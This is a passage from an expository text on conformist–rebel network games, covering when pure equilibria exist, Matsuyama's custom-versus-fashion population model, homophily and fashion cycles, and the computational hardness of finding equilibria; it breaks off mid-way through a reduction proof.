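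When b reaches 1/2, the end players become indifferent too, and their probabilities of heads can be any two numbers that add up to 1. The full set of equilibria is a chain of three line segments that runs from one pure equilibrium, through the half-and-half profile, to the other pure equilibrium. The chain has corners, so a weighted average of two equilibria is usually not an equilibrium, although it would be if all links were competitive.

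In the pure equilibria of this path, the middle player is indifferent between matching the other conformist and matching the rebel. If the stakes between the middle player and the rebel rise from 1 penny to 1.1, the middle player prefers to match the rebel, and no pure equilibrium remains. If the stakes fall to 0.9, the middle player strictly prefers to match the other conformist, which makes the two pure equilibria more secure.

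### Networks with a single type

A network of only conformists or only rebels always has a pure equilibrium. The proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each profile. When one player switches, this number changes by exactly what that player gains.

In such a network the two players on a link want the same thing from it, so every link either pleases both or displeases both. Let Φ be the number of links that please their players minus the number that displease them. When a player switches, each of that player's links flips between pleasing and displeasing, and all other links stay the same. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff. There are finitely many pure profiles, so at least one has the highest Φ. No player can gain by switching from that profile, since a gain would raise Φ further.

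The result is obvious for conformists, because they can all show heads. It is less obvious for rebels, since three rebels in a triangle cannot all differ from one another. But Φ reaches its highest value, 1, when two show heads and one shows tails. The two showing heads get 0 each and could not do better by switching, while the third gets 2.

Pei and colleagues use the same idea for rebels with stubborn neighbours and any number of actions. Their potential function in effect counts the links on which a rebel disagrees with the player they are linked to. The stakes can also differ between links, as long as both players on a link have the same stake in it.

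A network with even one conformist–rebel link has no potential function. If everyone else's choices stay fixed and these two players switch in turn, the conformist to match and the rebel to differ, both are back where they started after four switches. Their gains and losses on other links cancel out, but each switch gains the player who makes it 2 on the link they share. A potential function would therefore have to rise by 8 and also return to its original value, which is impossible. A pure equilibrium can still exist, as the path of three shows, but its existence has to be proved another way.

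### Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium

One way to prove that a pure equilibrium exists is to fix the choices of one type of player first. Jackson had noticed that a pure equilibrium exists if every player has at least as many conformist neighbours as rebel neighbours. Zhang, Cao and their co-authors showed in 2018 that only the conformists need to meet this condition. If all the conformists show heads, at least half of each conformist's neighbours match it, whatever the rebels do, so no conformist has a reason to switch. With the conformists' choices fixed, the game among the rebels has a potential function, so it has a pure equilibrium too.

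In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao and colleagues add stubborn players and prove that any one of these conditions is enough:

- No conformist shares a link with a rebel.
- For one of the two actions, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are conformists or stubborn players who take that action.
- The rebels can form a heads group and a tails group so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are rebels in the opposite group or stubborn players on the opposite action.

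If there are no conformist–rebel links, the game separates into two games, one for each type, and each has a potential function. An extension of the argument just given covers the condition on conformists. Under the condition on rebels, the order reverses and the rebels settle before the conformists.

The support condition for rebels is harder to meet than the similar one for conformists. Neighbouring conformists can support one another by all choosing the same action, but rebels must also be arranged so that neighbours can choose different actions. For example, suppose three rebels form a triangle and each has one conformist neighbour with no other links. Two thirds of each rebel's neighbours are then rebels. In a pure equilibrium, each conformist would match its rebel, so each rebel would have to differ from both of the others. This is impossible with only two actions, so no pure equilibrium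 exists. Having rebels as half of each rebel's neighbours is enough only when the links between rebels contain no ring of odd length, because the rebels can then alternate actions.

Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, express the conformist condition in terms of cohesiveness. A group is r-cohesive if each member has at least a share r of its links inside the group. In their model, every player has the same threshold r. Conformists prefer heads when more than a share r of their neighbours show heads, and rebels prefer heads when less than that share do. The game has an equilibrium in which all conformists show heads if the conformists are r-cohesive, and one in which they all show tails if they are (1 − r)-cohesive.

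Their example with one rebel and five conformists shows how much can depend on a single link. At first, there is a pure equilibrium in which the conformists all agree and the rebel opposes them. Removing a link between two conformists leaves one of them without enough conformist neighbours. This player can side with the rebel against the other four conformists, which gives a different pure equilibrium. Removing a second link between conformists leaves no pure equilibrium. The network with one link removed also shows that cohesiveness, though sufficient for a pure equilibrium, is not necessary. So does the alternating ring of four in the previous section, where no conformist has a conformist neighbour.

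### Stubborn players and unequal thresholds

To reduce every two-action game to one with conformists, rebels and stubborn players, Cao and colleagues first sort the players into types. Suppose that showing heads earns a player a against a neighbour on heads and b against a neighbour on tails, while showing tails earns c and d. If a share s of the neighbours show heads, heads is the better choice when

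(a − c)s > (d − b)(1 − s).

The two actions have equal payoffs when s equals the threshold τ = (d − b)/D, where D = a − c + d − b. If τ lies between 0 and 1, the player's type depends on the sign of D. When D is positive, the player prefers heads if s is above τ, and so behaves like a conformist with an unusual threshold. When D is negative, the player prefers heads if s is below τ, like a rebel. In all remaining cases, one action is at least as good as the other whatever the neighbours do, and the player counts as stubborn.

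Adding stubborn neighbours then moves every threshold to 1/2. For example, suppose a conformist with eight neighbours prefers heads only when more than six of them show it. Adding four neighbours who always show tails is enough, because heads then has a majority among the twelve exactly when more than six of the original eight show it.

A player with n neighbours and threshold τ needs |n − 2τn| extra neighbours if τn is a whole number. These extra neighbours show heads if τ is below 1/2 and tails if it is above. If τn is not a whole number, every threshold that puts τn between the same two whole numbers leads to the same behaviour, so the construction uses the midpoint between those numbers in place of τn.

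The extra players have one link each and never change their action, so the links among conformists and rebels stay the same. The guarantees of the previous subsection therefore still hold, with each player's own threshold in place of one half. For example, the conformists can all settle on heads if at least a share τ of each one's neighbours are conformists or stubborn players who always play heads. The reduction works only for two actions, because with three or more, a game with different payoff tables may have no equivalent game of conformists, rebels and stubborn players.

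### Equilibria when players see only some neighbours

So far every player has known what all the neighbours are doing, but Cao and colleagues also consider players who see each neighbour's choice only some of the time. In equilibrium, a player's choice must then be best against any subset of neighbours the player might see, even just one, so a conformist must match every neighbour and a rebel must differ from every neighbour.

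If each player's action must be a best response to every neighbor taken separately, a single link between a conformist and a rebel rules out a pure equilibrium, because the conformist wants to match and the rebel wants to differ. For example, a path of two conformists followed by a rebel has a pure equilibrium when players respond to all their neighbors together, but it fails this stricter condition because the middle conformist would switch if it saw only the rebel.

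Without competitive links, an equilibrium exists exactly when two conditions hold. All the stubborn neighbours of a connected cluster of conformists must take the same action. Each connected cluster of rebels must split into a heads group and a tails group with no links inside either one, and the stubborn neighbours of each group must take the opposite action to that group. In a connected network that contains all three types, every cluster has at least one stubborn neighbour, whose action determines what the whole cluster does, so there is at most one such equilibrium. The same network may have many pure equilibria if everyone sees everything.

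### Exact rules for simple networks

The guarantees above are sufficient conditions, and many networks that fail all of them still have a pure equilibrium. The exact rule for when one exists is known for a few simple shapes. Pei and colleagues give rules for several, including the complete network, in which every player is linked to every other. The table below covers networks with both types and no stubborn players. In it, c is the number of conformists, r is the number of rebels, and n is their total. In a star, c and r count only the outer players.

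| Network | A pure equilibrium exists with two actions if and only if | With m ≥ 3 actions if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | c > r, or n is odd | c > r/(m − 1) rounded up, or n is one more than a multiple of m |
| Path | two neighbours somewhere have the same type | every conformist has a conformist neighbour |
| Ring | two neighbours somewhere have the same type, or n is a multiple of 4 | every conformist has a conformist neighbour |
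| Star with a conformist at the centre | r ≤ c | r ≤ (m − 1)c |
| Star with a rebel at the centre | r ≥ c | r ≥ (m − 1)c |

Suppose h players in a complete network choose heads and t choose tails. A conformist on heads sees h − 1 others on heads and t on tails, and is content only if h − 1 ≥ t. In a pure equilibrium, all conformists must therefore be on the side with strictly more players, which we can call heads. A rebel on heads is content only if h − 1 ≤ t.

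1. If no rebel shows heads, the conformists are alone on the larger side, so c > r.
2. If some rebel does show heads, both inequalities hold, so h = t + 1 and the total number of players is odd.

Conversely, if c > r, the conformists can all show heads and the rebels tails. If n is odd and c is not greater than r, just enough rebels can join the conformists on heads to give heads a majority of one.

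When every player is paired with every other, matching pennies, with one conformist and one rebel, is the smallest game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. A four-player game also has none if one or two players are conformists, but it has one if three are.

Adding links within each type can change whether a network has a pure equilibrium. With only competitive links, the 50 conformists and 51 rebels of the previous section have no pure equilibrium, but adding all the links within each type creates one, because the total number of players is odd. With 52 rebels, the network with only competitive links has a pure equilibrium, and adding the other links removes it.

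The two-action rule can be extended to include stubborn players, who always show heads or always show tails. Let g be the difference in size between these two groups. If there is at least one conformist, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when c + g > r or the total number of players, including the stubborn ones, is odd. A surplus of stubborn players on one side therefore has the same effect as additional conformists.

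More actions help conformists on a complete network because rebels can spread out. With two actions, a game with four conformists and six rebels has no pure equilibrium. With three, it has one in which the conformists all choose the same action and the rebels split evenly between the other two. Each conformist then sees three other players on every action and has no reason to move, while a rebel who moved would share an action with more players.

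**Paths and rings.** With two actions, a path or ring of any length has a pure equilibrium if at least one pair of neighbours is of the same type. Those two can make choices that satisfy them both. The other players then choose in turn, moving outward from the pair, and each makes the choice it prefers given what its neighbour has already chosen. Every player is then satisfied with at least one neighbour, which is enough to keep it from switching because it has at most two. On a ring, the last player's choice may displease one of the original pair, but that player is still satisfied with the other.

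With a third action, a pure equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. A rebel with two neighbours can always find an action that neither of them uses, so in a pure equilibrium no rebel matches a neighbour. A conformist between two such rebels would then match nobody and could gain by copying one of them, so no pure equilibrium exists in this case.

The contrast between two and three actions is sharpest on long rings where each player's type is random. A long enough ring almost certainly contains two neighbours of the same type, which guarantees a pure equilibrium when players have two actions. It also almost certainly contains a conformist between two rebels, which rules out a pure equilibrium when players have three. Adding a third action can therefore eliminate a pure equilibrium on a ring, although it can create one on a complete network.

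Pei and colleagues allow stubborn players in games with three or more actions on paths and rings. For a conformist, a stubborn neighbour is as good as another conformist, since the conformist can copy it.

In a star network, each outer player's only neighbour is the central player, so outer conformists copy the centre's action and outer rebels avoid it. With two actions, the central player gets the outcome it wants only with outer players of its own type. A pure equilibrium therefore requires at least half of the outer players to share the centre's type.

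With m actions, the outer rebels can split among the m − 1 actions that the centre does not use. A central conformist wants no more rebels on any of those actions than there are outer conformists, while a central rebel wants at least as many on each. With two outer rebels, one outer conformist and two actions, a pure equilibrium exists only if the centre is a rebel. With three actions, one exists for either type of centre. With four, one exists only if the centre is a conformist, because the two outer rebels leave at least one action empty and a central rebel would switch to it.

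**Other trees.** A star is one kind of tree, and for trees in general Pei and colleagues give an algorithm instead of a formula. It starts with the players at the tips of the branches and works inward. For each player, it lists the replies to each possible action of the next player inward that allow an equilibrium in the whole branch from that player outward. At a tip, for example, a conformist can only copy the next player and a rebel can only differ. Further in, the algorithm keeps an action only if some combination of replies from the branches makes it a best response. If the last player has an action left, a pure equilibrium exists, and retracing the stored replies produces it.

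If the number of actions and the maximum number of neighbours are fixed, the running time grows linearly with the number of players. But on general networks, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

The reasoning about rings with three actions also applies to trees if there are more actions than any player has neighbours. Every conformist must have a conformist or stubborn neighbour, because a rebel can always choose an action that none of its neighbours plays. On a tree, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

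### A small structure that rules out any pure equilibrium

In larger networks, two players can be enough to prevent a pure equilibrium. Cao and colleagues describe a rebel with exactly three neighbours: a stubborn player on heads, a stubborn player on tails, and a conformist with no other neighbours. The stubborn players cancel each other out in the rebel's payoff, so the rebel cares only about differing from the conformist, while the conformist cares only about matching the rebel. The two are therefore playing matching pennies, and in every pure profile one of them can gain by switching, whatever the rest of the network does.

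In the general structure, a conformist and a rebel are linked, and all their other neighbours are stubborn. Each player's stubborn neighbours are split equally between heads and tails, so each player must have an odd number of neighbours. With m actions, the stubborn neighbours must be split equally among all m actions, so each player needs one neighbour more than a multiple of m. In the smallest case, the two players have no other neighbours and play matching pennies in isolation from the rest of the network.

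Cao and colleagues prove that large sparse random networks almost surely have no pure equilibrium. In these networks every pair of players has the same small chance of sharing a link, and the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the network grows. The proof assumes that types are assigned at random and that conformists, rebels and both kinds of stubborn player each make up a positive share of the population.

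Any given link then has a fixed, positive chance of connecting a blocking pair. The number of links, and so the expected number of blocking pairs, grows in proportion to the number of players. Distant parts of the network have almost no effect on each other, so the chance of having no blocking pair shrinks to zero as the network grows.

Pei and colleagues make this argument precise for a wider class of random networks and for any number of actions. They make three assumptions:

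1. The average of the squared number of neighbours stays bounded, which excludes networks dominated by a few enormous hubs.
2. Links between players with a suitable number of neighbours remain common as the network grows. For two actions, this means players with an odd number of neighbours, below some fixed limit.
3. Each player's type is random and independent of the others, and every type has a positive probability, including a stubborn type for each action.

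Under these assumptions, the number of blocking pairs has a mean that grows at least linearly with the number of players n and a variance that grows at most linearly. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random number is far from its mean, then implies that the probability of no blocking pair falls at least as fast as 1/n.

The assumptions exclude some important networks. With two actions, this blocking structure requires a player with an odd number of neighbours, so it cannot occur on a grid where everyone has four. Complete networks are excluded because they are not sparse, and a complete network with more conformists than rebels and no stubborn players has a pure equilibrium at any size.

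Networks may also have to be very large before they come close to the limit. Suppose the four types are equally common and there are two actions. In a sparse random network where players have four neighbours on average, the expected number of blocking pairs is about one for every 2,300 players. With an average of eight neighbours, it falls to one for every 140,000, and with sixteen, to one for every 430 million. Yet computer searches fail to find pure equilibria in networks of about 800 players with any of these averages. Blocking pairs cannot explain most of those failures, so either other obstacles are more common or the searches miss equilibria that exist.

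One such obstacle, which needs no stubborn players, is a rebel with three neighbours, two of whom are conformists with no other links. Both conformists will match the rebel, who then agrees with at least two of the three neighbours and wants to switch, so no pure equilibrium exists. By the same kind of counting, large sparse random networks almost surely contain this structure too, so they would lack pure equilibria even if nobody were stubborn.

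Stubborn neighbours never react to a blocking pair, so the rest of the network can settle as though the pair were absent. If the other players have a pure equilibrium among themselves, the whole network has an equilibrium in which only the conformist and the rebel in the pair toss coins. A network of a million people can therefore lack a pure equilibrium even though all but two of them could make a definite choice and have no reason to change it.

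## Large populations whose members meet at random

A single pair of players can prevent a network from having a pure equilibrium, but in a large population one pair barely changes the share of people who choose heads. Similarly, whether a style of dress will last depends on how many people wear it rather than who they are. Population models therefore omit individual links and track two numbers, the share of conformists who choose heads and the share of rebels who do.

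Kiminori Matsuyama's *Custom versus Fashion* (1991, revised 1992) models a population of conformists and rebels who meet in pairs at random and play the same two-player games as linked players on a network. Nobody knows beforehand whom they will meet, so each person makes the same choice whoever the partner is. The population settles into an even split between the two choices, adopts a lasting custom, or cycles forever, depending on how many conformists there are and how often the two types meet.

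### Who meets whom

Let θ be the share of conformists in the population and β the bias towards meeting the other type. Each possible pair has weight β if its members are of different types and 1 − β if they are of the same type. At β = 1/2, people meet without regard to type. They meet the other type more often than by chance when β is above 1/2, and less often when it is below.

Best responses depend on two ratios. For every meeting with another conformist, a conformist has m meetings with rebels. For every meeting with another rebel, a rebel has m\* meetings with conformists:

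m = β(1 − θ) / ((1 − β)θ) and m\* = βθ / ((1 − β)(1 − θ)).

The product of the ratios, mm\* = (β/(1 − β))², depends only on the bias, so it is greater than 1 exactly when the bias is above 1/2. Their quotient, m\*/m = (θ/(1 − θ))², depends only on the share of conformists, so m\* is greater than m exactly when conformists are the majority.

### Best responses and equilibria

Let X be the share of conformists showing heads minus the share showing tails, and let Y be the same difference among rebels. Both range from −1 to +1. For example, if 70 percent of conformists show heads, X is 0.4.

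For each meeting with a conformist, whose choice leans towards heads by X, a conformist has m meetings with rebels, whose choices lean by Y. Rebels weigh the two leads with m\* instead and want the opposite result. Therefore

- conformists prefer heads when X + mY > 0, and
- rebels prefer heads when m\*X + Y < 0.

If both expressions are zero, everyone is indifferent. Unless mm\* = 1, this occurs only at X = Y = 0, the half-and-half state, which is always an equilibrium.

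To find the others, suppose that all conformists show heads. Rebels then prefer tails as long as Y is above −m\*. If m\* is at least 1, all rebels end up showing tails, and the conformists keep showing heads only if m is at most 1. If m\* is below 1, the rebels stop at Y = −m\*, where their incentive to avoid conformists balances their incentive to avoid one another. The conformists then have no reason to switch to tails if mm\* is at most 1.

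In the remaining kind of equilibrium, all rebels show tails and the conformists are divided at X = m, where the conformists' lead towards heads exactly offsets the rebels they meet on tails. This requires m to be below 1, and mm\* to be at least 1 so that the rebels would not gain by switching to heads. Every equilibrium except half-and-half has a mirror image with heads and tails exchanged. Leaving aside exact ties, the full list is as follows.

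| Condition | Number of equilibria | Equilibria besides half-and-half |
|---|---|---|
| mm\* < 1 | three | all conformists on one side, with the rebels leaning or wholly on the other |
| mm\* > 1 and m < 1 | five | all conformists on one side and all rebels on the other; also, all rebels on one side and the conformists divided |
| mm\* > 1 and m > 1 | one | none |

The tie at mm\* = 1 describes a population that mixes without bias, so conformists and rebels face the same cross-section of people. Every state in which the whole population splits evenly is then an equilibrium. If conformists are the majority, there are also two equilibria with all conformists on one side and all rebels on the other.

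### Which equilibria last

After a small disturbance, a population may return to an equilibrium or drift away from it. To find out which, Matsuyama lets players reconsider at random moments. A player whose turn has come takes the best response to the current shares and keeps it until the next turn. Only a few people reconsider at any one time, so the shares move gradually. In units of the average wait between turns,

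dX/dt = 1 − X while conformists prefer heads, and −1 − X while they prefer tails,

and Y follows the same rule with the rebels' preference.

If mm\* is below 1, an even split is unstable. Any small lead for one side among conformists draws more conformists to it, and they meet rebels too rarely for the rebels to reverse it. Eventually all conformists choose the same side, an outcome Matsuyama calls a custom. Which side they choose depends on where the population started.

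The five-equilibrium case also ends in a custom, with all rebels opposed to it. Once all the conformists play heads and all the rebels play tails, conformists still meet enough of their own type to keep playing heads. The two equilibria with divided conformists are unstable, because a slight increase in the share of conformists playing heads makes heads better for all of them, and a slight decrease makes tails better.

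When m and mm\* are both above 1, no custom can hold, because conformists meet more rebels than conformists and would abandon any side that all the rebels opposed. The only equilibrium left is half-and-half, but play may not reach it. When most conformists play heads, the rebels switch to tails. Conformists meet so many rebels that they follow after a delay, the rebels then return to heads, and the conformists follow again.

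Whether these swings die out depends on how much company each type keeps with itself. Conformists strengthen any lead that arises within their own ranks, whereas rebels weaken any lead within theirs. If m is smaller than m\*, conformists have relatively more contact with their own type than rebels do, and the strengthening wins. The algebra confirms this when both ratios are above 1. Close to half-and-half, each half-turn multiplies the size of the swing by

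(m + 1)(m\* − 1) / ((m − 1)(m\* + 1)),

which is greater than 1 exactly when m < m\*. The swings then grow until they reach a limit cycle, a closed loop that neighbouring paths approach. If m is equal to or greater than m\*, they shrink and the population settles at half-and-half. It also settles there when m\* is below 1.

When the bias β is above 1/2, the population settles at half-and-half if the share θ of conformists is at most 1/2, cycles if θ is between 1/2 and β, and forms a custom if θ is above β.

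### A bias of 0.7

If the bias is 0.7, each possible pair of different types has 7/3 times the weight of a pair of the same type. Only the share of conformists then matters.

| Conformists | m | m\* | Conformists' meetings that are with rebels | Rebels' meetings that are with conformists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5 | 1.56 | 78% | 61% | half-and-half |
| 60% | 1.56 | 3.5 | 61% | 78% | endless cycle |
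| 80% | 0.58 | 9.33 | 37% | 90% | custom |

With 40 percent conformists, rebels still turn first and conformists follow. Each swing is less than 40 percent as large as the one before, so the population soon settles.

Exchanging the numbers of conformists and rebels exchanges m and m\*, and now the swings last. The lead of heads within each type moves between +L and −L, where

L = (m\* − m) / (mm\* − 1) = 0.4375.

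Both types therefore swing between 28 and 72 percent on heads. At the conformists' peak of 72 percent, only 36 percent of rebels are on heads, and the conformists begin to follow them to tails. When the conformists have fallen to 56 percent and the rebels to 28, the rebels start returning to heads. Most conformists are still on heads at that point, but too many other rebels are on tails. The conformists keep moving to tails for another 0.69 of the average wait before they too start returning to heads. A full cycle takes 1.88 times the average wait, so a typical player reconsiders about twice per cycle.

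The cycle changes a lot as the share of conformists approaches 70 percent. At 69 percent, the share of each type following a given custom swings between about 3 and 97 percent, and one cycle takes 6.7 times the average wait. The population spends most of this time near one custom or the other. Above 70 percent, the population stops at one of them.

At 80 percent, a conformist meets a rebel in only 37 percent of meetings and can ignore them. If heads is the custom, conformists gain an average of 0.26 pennies per meeting and rebels 0.81, compared with 0 for both at half-and-half. Rebels do better because nearly everyone they meet is a conformist, who can be expected to play heads.

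Rebels can still overturn a weak custom. Suppose all the rebels show tails. If more than 79 percent of conformists show heads, the remaining conformists will switch to heads too. If only 75 percent show heads, conformists start switching to tails, the rebels eventually switch to heads, and the population ends up with the opposite custom.

### Homophily and fashion cycles

Homophily is the tendency of players to link to or meet others of their own type, so in Matsuyama's model it is the reverse of the bias. Zhang and colleagues studied the same question on networks in 2018 and found that lower homophily generally promotes fashion cycles.

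They supported this in three ways. First, when everyone is of one type, the game has a potential function, which makes cycles unlikely. Second, they combined a partial version of this argument with a stability analysis of differential equations that approximate random best-response play. Third, their simulations on various networks agreed with the approximation.

In Matsuyama's model, reducing homophily never produces a cycle if rebels are the majority. With 60 percent conformists, there is a custom when the bias toward cross-type meetings is below 0.6 and a cycle when it is above 0.6, but the swings shrink as the bias increases further. The share of each type playing heads moves between 28 and 72 percent at a bias of 0.7, but only between about 45 and 55 percent at 0.9. If all meetings are between different types, the game is purely competitive and the population settles at half heads and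 half tails. Large cycles need cross-type meetings, which keep conformists following rebels and rebels moving away from conformists, but they also need enough meetings among conformists for heads or tails to build up a lead.

### From meetings to links

Applying this reasoning to an actual network requires replacing the meeting rates with counts of links. In *Dynamic Games on Arbitrary Networks with Two Types of Players* (2024), Pei, Cressman and Zhang developed a general method for two types of players. They approximated a best-response process with differential equations, which can be used to study where play is heading without first solving the NP-hard problem of finding a pure equilibrium. Cao and colleagues extended the method to stubborn players in *Network games with heterogeneous players*.

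Their homophily index h(C, C) is the share of conformists' neighbours who are conformists, counted over all the links that conformists have. The index h(C, R) is the share who are rebels, and similar indices describe rebels' neighbours and the stubborn players on each side. If x and y are the shares of conformists and rebels on heads, and h(C, H) is the share of conformists' neighbours who are stubbornly on heads, then a conformist sees heads from a fraction

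h(C, C)x + h(C, R)y + h(C, H)

of neighbours on average. Conformists move towards heads when this is above 1/2 and towards tails when it is below. Rebels do the reverse with their own indices.

This calculation averages twice. It gives every conformist the same mixture of neighbours, and it assumes that those neighbours choose heads as often as the rest of their type. With many players who update one at a time, the shares then follow

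dx/dt = (1 − x) × (rate of switching to heads) − x × (rate of switching to tails),

and a similar equation for y. Only the rate towards the better action is above zero. Unlike in Matsuyama's model, the rate falls to zero as the gain from switching does, so players who are almost indifferent hardly move.

Without stubborn players, the indices reduce to Matsuyama's ratios. If the network has a links between conformists, b links between rebels and k links between the types, then

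m = h(C, R)/h(C, C) = k/2a and m\* = h(R, C)/h(R, R) = k/2b.

The 2 appears because a link within a type gives two players a neighbour of their own type. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations can have a limit cycle only if

k > 2√(ab),

which is the same as mm\* > 1, or a bias above 1/2. With 100 links between conformists and 25 between rebels, a cycle needs more than 100 cross-type links. When k is below 2√(ab), the equations have stable resting points at which all conformists make the same choice, as in Matsuyama's model.

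### A gap in the limit-cycle theorem

The two accounts also agree that the half-and-half state is stable when mm\* > 1 and m > m\*, but they disagree when mm\* > 1 and m < m\*. Cao and colleagues state in a theorem that a limit cycle emerges if h(C, R)h(R, C) > h(C, C)h(R, R), h(C, C) > h(R, R), and the equations have a resting point at which both types are divided. Without stubborn players, that point always exists, and the other two conditions become mm\* > 1 and m < m\*. Matsuyama's cycles meet these conditions, but so do his customs with five equilibria.

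In the example with 100 and 25 links within the types, the theorem predicts a cycle whenever k, the number of cross-type links, is above 100. Matsuyama's rule predicts a cycle only when k is above 200, since m = k/200 must exceed 1. When k is 150, m is 0.75 and m\* is 3, so Matsuyama's rule predicts a custom. Cao and colleagues' own table of resting points lists both customs as stable for these values.

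The proof in their appendix does not resolve the conflict. It shows that the divided resting point is unstable and that paths turn clockwise around it. The argument is that these paths must therefore approach a cycle. But a path that spirals outwards may also end at a stable corner, where all conformists are on one side and all rebels on the other, and the proof does not rule this out.

Matsuyama's dynamics end at a custom when m is below 1, because conformists moving towards a custom have no reason to turn back before they reach it. The network equations give the same outcome for his 80 percent example if players switch at a rate proportional to their gain. A numerical solution that starts near half-and-half spirals outwards and comes to rest at a custom. When m is only slightly below 1, nearly indifferent players switch slowly, which may allow a cycle to survive beside the two customs,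 but that would need a separate proof. The theorem holds for the case without stubborn players with the added condition m > 1, which removes the stable corners. The requirement k > 2√(ab) does not change, because it is only a necessary condition for a cycle.

### How accurate the approximation is

Cao and colleagues compared the equations with simulated networks of 500 and 1,000 players who had 16 neighbours on average. They tried 56 combinations of homophily indices with one set of stubborn players and 48 with another, and started each combination from 16 pairs of initial shares. For each run they recorded the larger of the two errors in the final shares of conformists and rebels playing heads.

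The average error was between 0.16 and 0.18. With an error of this size, a prediction of 60 percent on heads could correspond to an actual figure of 43 or 77 percent. Runs that missed the predicted point by less than 0.5 contributed 0.11 to 0.12 of the average. Larger misses contributed the remaining 0.05 to 0.07, and Cao and colleagues attribute these to runs that reached a different resting point from the predicted one. Errors were largest when there were two stable resting points or when a small change in the indices would have changed how many there were.

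Doubling the population barely reduced the average error, which fell from 0.176 to 0.175 with one set of stubborn players and from 0.161 to 0.160 with the other. A larger population reduces the noise in the overall shares, but a player with about 16 neighbours still sees a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

The approximation loses further accuracy if players have unequal thresholds. In it, Cao and colleagues treat every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 as 1/2, instead of adding stubborn neighbours as they do in their exact conversion. In their simulations, the resulting error tended to increase with the spread of the thresholds.

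Cao and colleagues also tried the method on friendship data from 13 Spanish schools with 3,395 students. They simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than having the students play it. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises a neighbour's by 2. They used each student's answers to questions about sharing money to set how much that student cared about others' payoffs, and added a reward for agreeing with friends and differing from enemies. Only three schools contained both conformists and rebels.

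| | First school | Second school | Third school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 223 | 208 | 319 |
| Conformists | 7 | 43 | 47 |
| Rebels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperation predicted by the equations | 78.0% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Cooperation with simplified types | 77.8% | 81.5% | 79.8% |
| Cooperation with the full payoffs | 77.6% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The predictions are within one percentage point of the simplified game and at most 5.2 points from the full one. This is a much easier test than the artificial networks, because most students were stubborn and the prediction is essentially that every conformist joins the stubborn cooperators. With only one or two in a school, rebels had little opportunity to influence anyone.

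The schools illustrate why many cross-type links are not enough for a cycle. No rebel was linked to another rebel, so b was 0 and even one cross-type link satisfied k > 2√(ab). Yet no cycle arose, because conformists had far more stubborn cooperators than stubborn defectors among their neighbours, and the stubborn cooperators kept the conformists cooperating.

### When players see only some of their neighbours

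The same equations help describe players who see each neighbour's choice only some of the time. Best-response play reaches an equilibrium from any starting point if that equilibrium holds whichever neighbours a player sees and every cluster of conformists or rebels has a stubborn neighbour. Cao and colleagues prove that otherwise play approaches a unique stationary distribution. The long-run probability of each combination of choices then does not depend on the starting point, although individual players keep switching.

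The proof relies on chance observations of a single neighbour. In a linked conformist–rebel pair, a suitable series of these observations can lead either player to take either action. Their choices can then influence others along a chain of neighbours, so the population can move from any profile to any other.

In simulations with 1,000 players, Cao and colleagues set the chance of seeing each neighbour at 10 or 50 percent and ran the game for a million steps. When players saw everything and the network had several pure equilibria, the starting shares determined which equilibrium they reached. When sight was limited, the long-run shares were the same from every start and generally close to a stable resting point of the equations. In networks without a pure equilibrium, the chance of seeing a neighbour had little effect on the average.

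Limited sight thus removes, in principle, the lasting effect of history that Matsuyama found in customs. But in a large population, the series of glimpses needed to overturn a custom may be so improbable that the old custom survives for a very long time. Cao and colleagues leave open which stable resting point the long-run distribution favours when the equations have more than one.

### What the averages hide

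The share of players choosing heads can stay nearly constant while individuals keep switching, because about as many move to heads as move away. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated networks, half of conformists' neighbours were rebels and half of rebels' neighbours were conformists. The equations predict that the population will settle with about 64 percent of conformists and 27 percent of rebels choosing heads. But the network has no pure equilibrium, so some player always has a reason to switch.

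Because the indices are averages, they also cannot show which individuals have the neighbours they need. Suppose that conformists have, on average, slightly more conformist than rebel neighbours. If this is true of every conformist, a custom is a pure equilibrium, as the existence results for fixed networks establish. But the same average can arise when half the conformists have almost only conformist neighbours and the other half have almost only rebels, in which case the second half would abandon the custom.

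Even identical players in identical positions can behave differently from what the indices suggest. Rings of six and eight players with alternating types have the same homophily indices, and the equations treat both as a purely competitive population that settles at half-and-half, but only the ring of eight has a pure equilibrium. The arrangement of links also affects whether play comes to rest. In *Dynamic matching pennies on networks*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that when all players update at once, almost every assignment of types on a line or ring leads to a pure equilibrium, but about half of those on a star lead to a repeating cycle.

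## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Once a network contains cooperative links, the linear program for all-competitive networks no longer applies. Deciding whether such a network has a pure equilibrium is a separate problem from finding an equilibrium of any kind, pure or mixed. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it does not give a fast way to find one.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of players might then multiply the time by four or eight. The time needed to search through all pure profiles grows much faster, because if each player has two actions, each additional player doubles it. Problems with fast algorithms make up the class P.

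### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Anyone can check a proposed pure equilibrium quickly by counting each player's neighbours on heads and on tails. Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is therefore a question in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where a yes has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

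In *The fashion game*, Cao and Yang proved that deciding whether a conformist–rebel game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. As Cao and colleagues point out, finding a pure equilibrium is therefore hard even when there is one. An algorithm that quickly found one whenever it existed could also be used to decide whether one exists, because if it reached its time limit without finding an equilibrium, there would be none.

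Such proofs usually work by reduction, a fast procedure that turns every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013) give a short one in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*. In their game, every player is a rebel and links run one way, so a player can respond to another who does not respond in return. Their known hard problem is whether the members of an ordinary network can form two groups of equal size so that each member has at least as many neighbours in the other group as in their own. Bazgan and co-authors had already shown that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

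The reduction turns the members into rebels and adds six more:

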